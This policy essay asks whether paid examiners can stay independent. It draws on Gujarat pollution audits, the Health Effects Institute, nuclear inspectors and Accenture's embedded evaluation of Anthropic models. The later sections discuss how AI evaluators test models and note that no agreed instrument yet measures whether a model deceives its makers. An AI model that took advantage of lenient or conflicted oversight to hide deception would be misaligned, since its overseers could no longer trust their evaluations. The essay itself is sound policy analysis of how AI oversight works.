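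A company can pay for an examination without controlling it. Someone also has to choose the examiner, set the fee and decide what to publish. A company that makes all these decisions can hire a lenient examiner, underpay a thorough one and withhold an unfavorable report. If it only supplies the money, for example through a compulsory levy, it can do none of those things.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

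The strongest evidence that such arrangements change what examiners report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution board. The other rules looked strict. Audit teams had to have scientific degrees and renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

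*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Most of the plants made textiles, and auditing a textile plant properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 on average for an audit, so many auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings.

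With the pollution board's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233, which they picked by lottery. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

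Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, many of them only just. The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully about the plants that hadn't hired them. So the old system didn't fail just because it attracted dishonest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, a modest drop relative to the variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The pollution board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest reading. More truthful audits might not have changed emissions without a regulator willing to punish polluters.

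Duflo and her colleagues tested the four changes as a single package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They did find some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also think the parts needed each other, and a calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in future profit from a client, and a strict report would lower the chance of keeping that client from 90% to 60%. A lenient report is then worth

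(0.9 − 0.6) × $10 million = $3 million

even if the contract pays the same fee whatever the auditor finds. If a back-check has a 20% chance of exposing the leniency, the penalty has to exceed $15 million to deter it (3 / 0.2). Random assignment removes the $3 million, because the client no longer decides whom to rehire. The client could still offer a bribe, though, and back-checks make that riskier to accept.

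This experiment offers limited support for industry funding, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves and the plants didn't pay for the better audits. A compulsory levy on the plants would probably have worked about as well, since no plant could have used it to reward its auditor, but the experiment didn't test one. The new rules also didn't stop plants from avoiding the audit altogether, and around three in ten plants in each group filed no report in a given year.

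### The Health Effects Institute

For more than forty years, American vehicle makers have pooled money for research on the health effects of air pollution through the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston. According to the institute, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the industry's chief executives discussed finding a better way to produce science that both could trust in 1978 and 1979. They launched the institute in 1980. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers that shared its costs with the EPA. The EPA contributed $25 million for 2015 to 2020 (EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019)).

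The EPA and the manufacturers agree on the members of the institute's board, but the board consults neither sponsor when it appoints the scientists who do the work. A Research Committee chooses studies by competition, and a separate Review Committee examines the finished results. This division is useful because people who have picked a study and supervised it for years want it to succeed. The institute publishes every result with the Review Committee's commentary, so a sponsor can't suppress an unwelcome one the way a drug company might suppress a failed trial. HEI Energy, a branch that studies oil and gas drilling, divides the work the same way.

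In the late 1990s the Health Effects Institute took on a dispute over evidence that the public couldn't see. Harvard researchers led by Douglas Dockery had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after allowing for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city (Steubenville, Ohio) than in the cleanest (Portage, Wisconsin). The EPA relied partly on this Six Cities study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

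Both sponsors had reason to watch closely. The EPA's new limits would have lost much of their support if the study had been discredited, and vehicle makers and other industries stood to pay for those limits. The institute gave the job to a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician in Ottawa. The team compared a sample of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates and repeated the calculations. In 2000 it reported few errors in the records and an increase of 28%, close to Harvard's 26%. It also found the link when it analysed the data in many other ways.

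Krewski's team also reported complications. Pollution seemed to affect people with less education more strongly, and in a larger study that the team checked at the same time, sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths, as were fine particles. The team's work helped the EPA more than the industry, but it also gave the agency's critics some new material.

The reanalysis could show that Harvard had handled its data properly, but not that six cities were enough to settle the matter, since cities differ in many ways besides their air. It also didn't end the argument about hidden data. In January 2021 the EPA itself, under President Trump, adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data the public couldn't examine. A court threw out the rule a few weeks later.

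METR's reading of Anthropic's redacted evidence raised a similar problem, but neither Harvard nor the EPA picked Krewski's team, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

### Two kinds of nuclear inspector

The nuclear power industry founded its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta in 1979. A presidential commission had urged the utilities to set and police their own standards after the accident at Three Mile Island that March. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. The utilities' chief executives hear the ratings at a private meeting, but INPO doesn't release them to the public. The industry's insurer charges more to cover a plant with a poor rating.

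The industry pays for these inspections, supplies many of the inspectors and keeps the results secret. Although this sounds even worse than Gujarat's old system, utilities have a reason to want honest ratings, because another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. Gujarat's textile plants lacked this incentive because a plant that polluted a river didn't harm its competitors in this way.

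Even so, INPO struggled when a utility ignored it. It had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the utility's top executives soon left. INPO's inspectors had understood the problem, but the utility didn't have to act on their findings until the regulator stepped in.

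The secrecy has a purpose, since plant staff may admit more to a visitor who won't publish what they say. Public Citizen, a group founded by Ralph Nader, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, partly because INPO had provided them voluntarily and might stop if they were released. INPO may well have made plants safer, but outsiders can't become more confident in a particular plant because of a rating they can't see.

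Nuclear plants pay for the NRC's resident inspectors, who work on site every day and publish their findings. The agency began posting them in the late 1970s and normally keeps at least two at each site. Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, and the agency bills plants for inspectors' time by the hour. But a plant can't choose its inspector, negotiate the rate or refuse to pay after a bad report. Inspectors can't own shares in the companies they inspect, and the NRC has long limited them to seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff.

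These protections didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the resident inspectors nor INPO had caught it. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection of the lid, in large part to spare its owner the expense. The NRC's own income wasn't at risk, but its officials had apparently come to feel responsible for limiting the owner's costs, which can happen at a regulator however it is funded.

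### Accenture inside Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced Accenture's role as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also said the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

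Accenture has a second reason to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell AI to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic (2025)). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture reported that Claude was dangerous, it would be criticising a product that its consultants recommend to clients.

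That commercial tie probably matters more than the evaluation fees. Accenture plans to invest about $200 million a year in this work. Even if the fees were that large, they would be only about 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose them, but losing the rest of its business with Anthropic would hurt it much more.

The best-known warning about scrutiny paid for by its subject comes from accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and slightly more for other services, including consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing huge debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

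*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, set a stricter standard. Its more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture doesn't meet the second condition. The signatories would let a company pay its evaluator if the payment didn't depend on the findings, but they also want funding to continue after an unflattering report. Many of them run evaluation groups that could compete with Accenture for the work, so the ban on other business suits them, but it is much the same rule that Congress imposed on accountants.

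The forum's members have ties of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the same people appear at several of the forum's twelve organisations, many of which grew with money from effective altruists. One METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. METR, which works inside Anthropic without pay, has these ties but not Accenture's kind of conflict.

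Bak-Coleman also notes that embedded evaluation borrows from the NRC's resident inspectors. The table compares these arrangements and shows that Accenture's position at Anthropic is closer to that of Gujarat's old auditors.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the examiner | Who sets the fee | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant and the auditor | They go to the plant and the regulator |
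| Gujarat, experiment | A pool raised by researchers | A lottery | The researchers | They go to the plant and the regulator |
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle makers | A committee the sponsors don't appoint | The institute | The institute publishes all of them |
| INPO | The utilities | INPO | INPO and its members | INPO keeps them confidential |
| NRC resident inspectors | The plants, through compulsory fees | The NRC | The NRC, under a law of Congress | The NRC publishes reports |
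| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The two companies | No standard exists yet |

The comparison may be a little unfair to Accenture, which has a far more valuable reputation than a small audit firm in Surat. If Accenture cleared a model that later caused a disaster, its other clients might leave. But Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation too, and a partner can care more about a client that pays this year than about a disaster that might not happen.

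Anthropic deserves some credit for criticising its own arrangement. It can't create an industry pool alone, and waiting for one would have delayed outside scrutiny of models it was already building. But it could have hired a firm that didn't also sell Anthropic's products.

### Pools and public money

In October 2026 Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill that would let companies keep paying their own evaluators. Under the terms described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its most capable models. The company could pay them if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing.

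The payment rule would stop a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but apparently not from hiring a different auditor next time. In the earlier calculation, the auditor's fee didn't depend on the findings either, and leniency was still worth $3 million. The duty to report to the government is a better protection, because the company couldn't keep the most alarming findings to itself. But Gujarat's auditors also had to send their results to the regulator, and they falsified many of them.

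A shared pool would break the link between a company and its evaluator if someone other than the companies ran it. The Health Effects Institute also benefited from having two sponsors that wanted different things. AI companies compete with each other, but most of them would benefit if the public thought AI was safe, so a pool that they alone financed and governed might favour reassuring evaluators. The utilities shared a similar interest and still built a fairly strict inspectorate, but they did so after an accident had frightened them and under a regulator that could shut their plants.

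Public money already pays for some testing. The American and British governments' AI institutes have worked with Anthropic to test the defences that stop people from misusing its models (Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*). The companies don't pay or choose the institutes' staff, but they decide whether to cooperate, so the institutes depend on them for access much as METR does.

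Three members of Congress, including the Republican Celeste Maloy, want to go further. On November 19, 2026, they released an outline of a bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). This is apparently the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that, according to Transformer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would be more like the NRC's resident inspectors than anyone now working at Anthropic is, because the company couldn't choose or remove them. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and if it did, most of the measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

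### Cost, expertise and politics

Honest scrutiny costs more than dishonest scrutiny. In Gujarat, the flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. Anthropic can afford this, but a start-up might not be able to. Charging every developer the same fee would therefore revive the accusation that large AI companies want rules that shut out their rivals. A levy that rose with revenue would be less open to that accusation.

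Expertise is harder to obtain. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms, so the researchers could assign auditors by lottery. Anthropic has named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. A lottery among so few would do less to separate evaluators from companies, because each evaluator would soon have worked with most of the companies. Governments could train their own experts, but an AI company can offer those experts shares worth many times a civil servant's salary. Staff borrowed from the companies, as INPO borrows staff from its members, would bring their friendships and financial interests in those companies along with their knowledge.

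The evaluators' work would also be difficult to check. An engineering college could return to a factory ten days later and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring how likely a model is to deceive its makers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. A second team could at least repeat a particular test, and the forum's letter takes a step towards this by asking companies to let in several evaluators and allow them to say where they disagree. But if two teams reached different conclusions, nobody could be sure which of them had been lenient.

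Government evaluators would be exposed to political pressure. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. That month the Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump has since called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax. An evaluator in his administration might hesitate to report evidence supporting that fear, and a president with the opposite view could use inspections to punish a company he disliked.

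The bills before Congress would put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow. The AEC similarly had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. It paid for its own safety research, chose the contractors and had no obligation to the reactor makers, but it still tried to keep the failed cooling tests in Idaho from the public.
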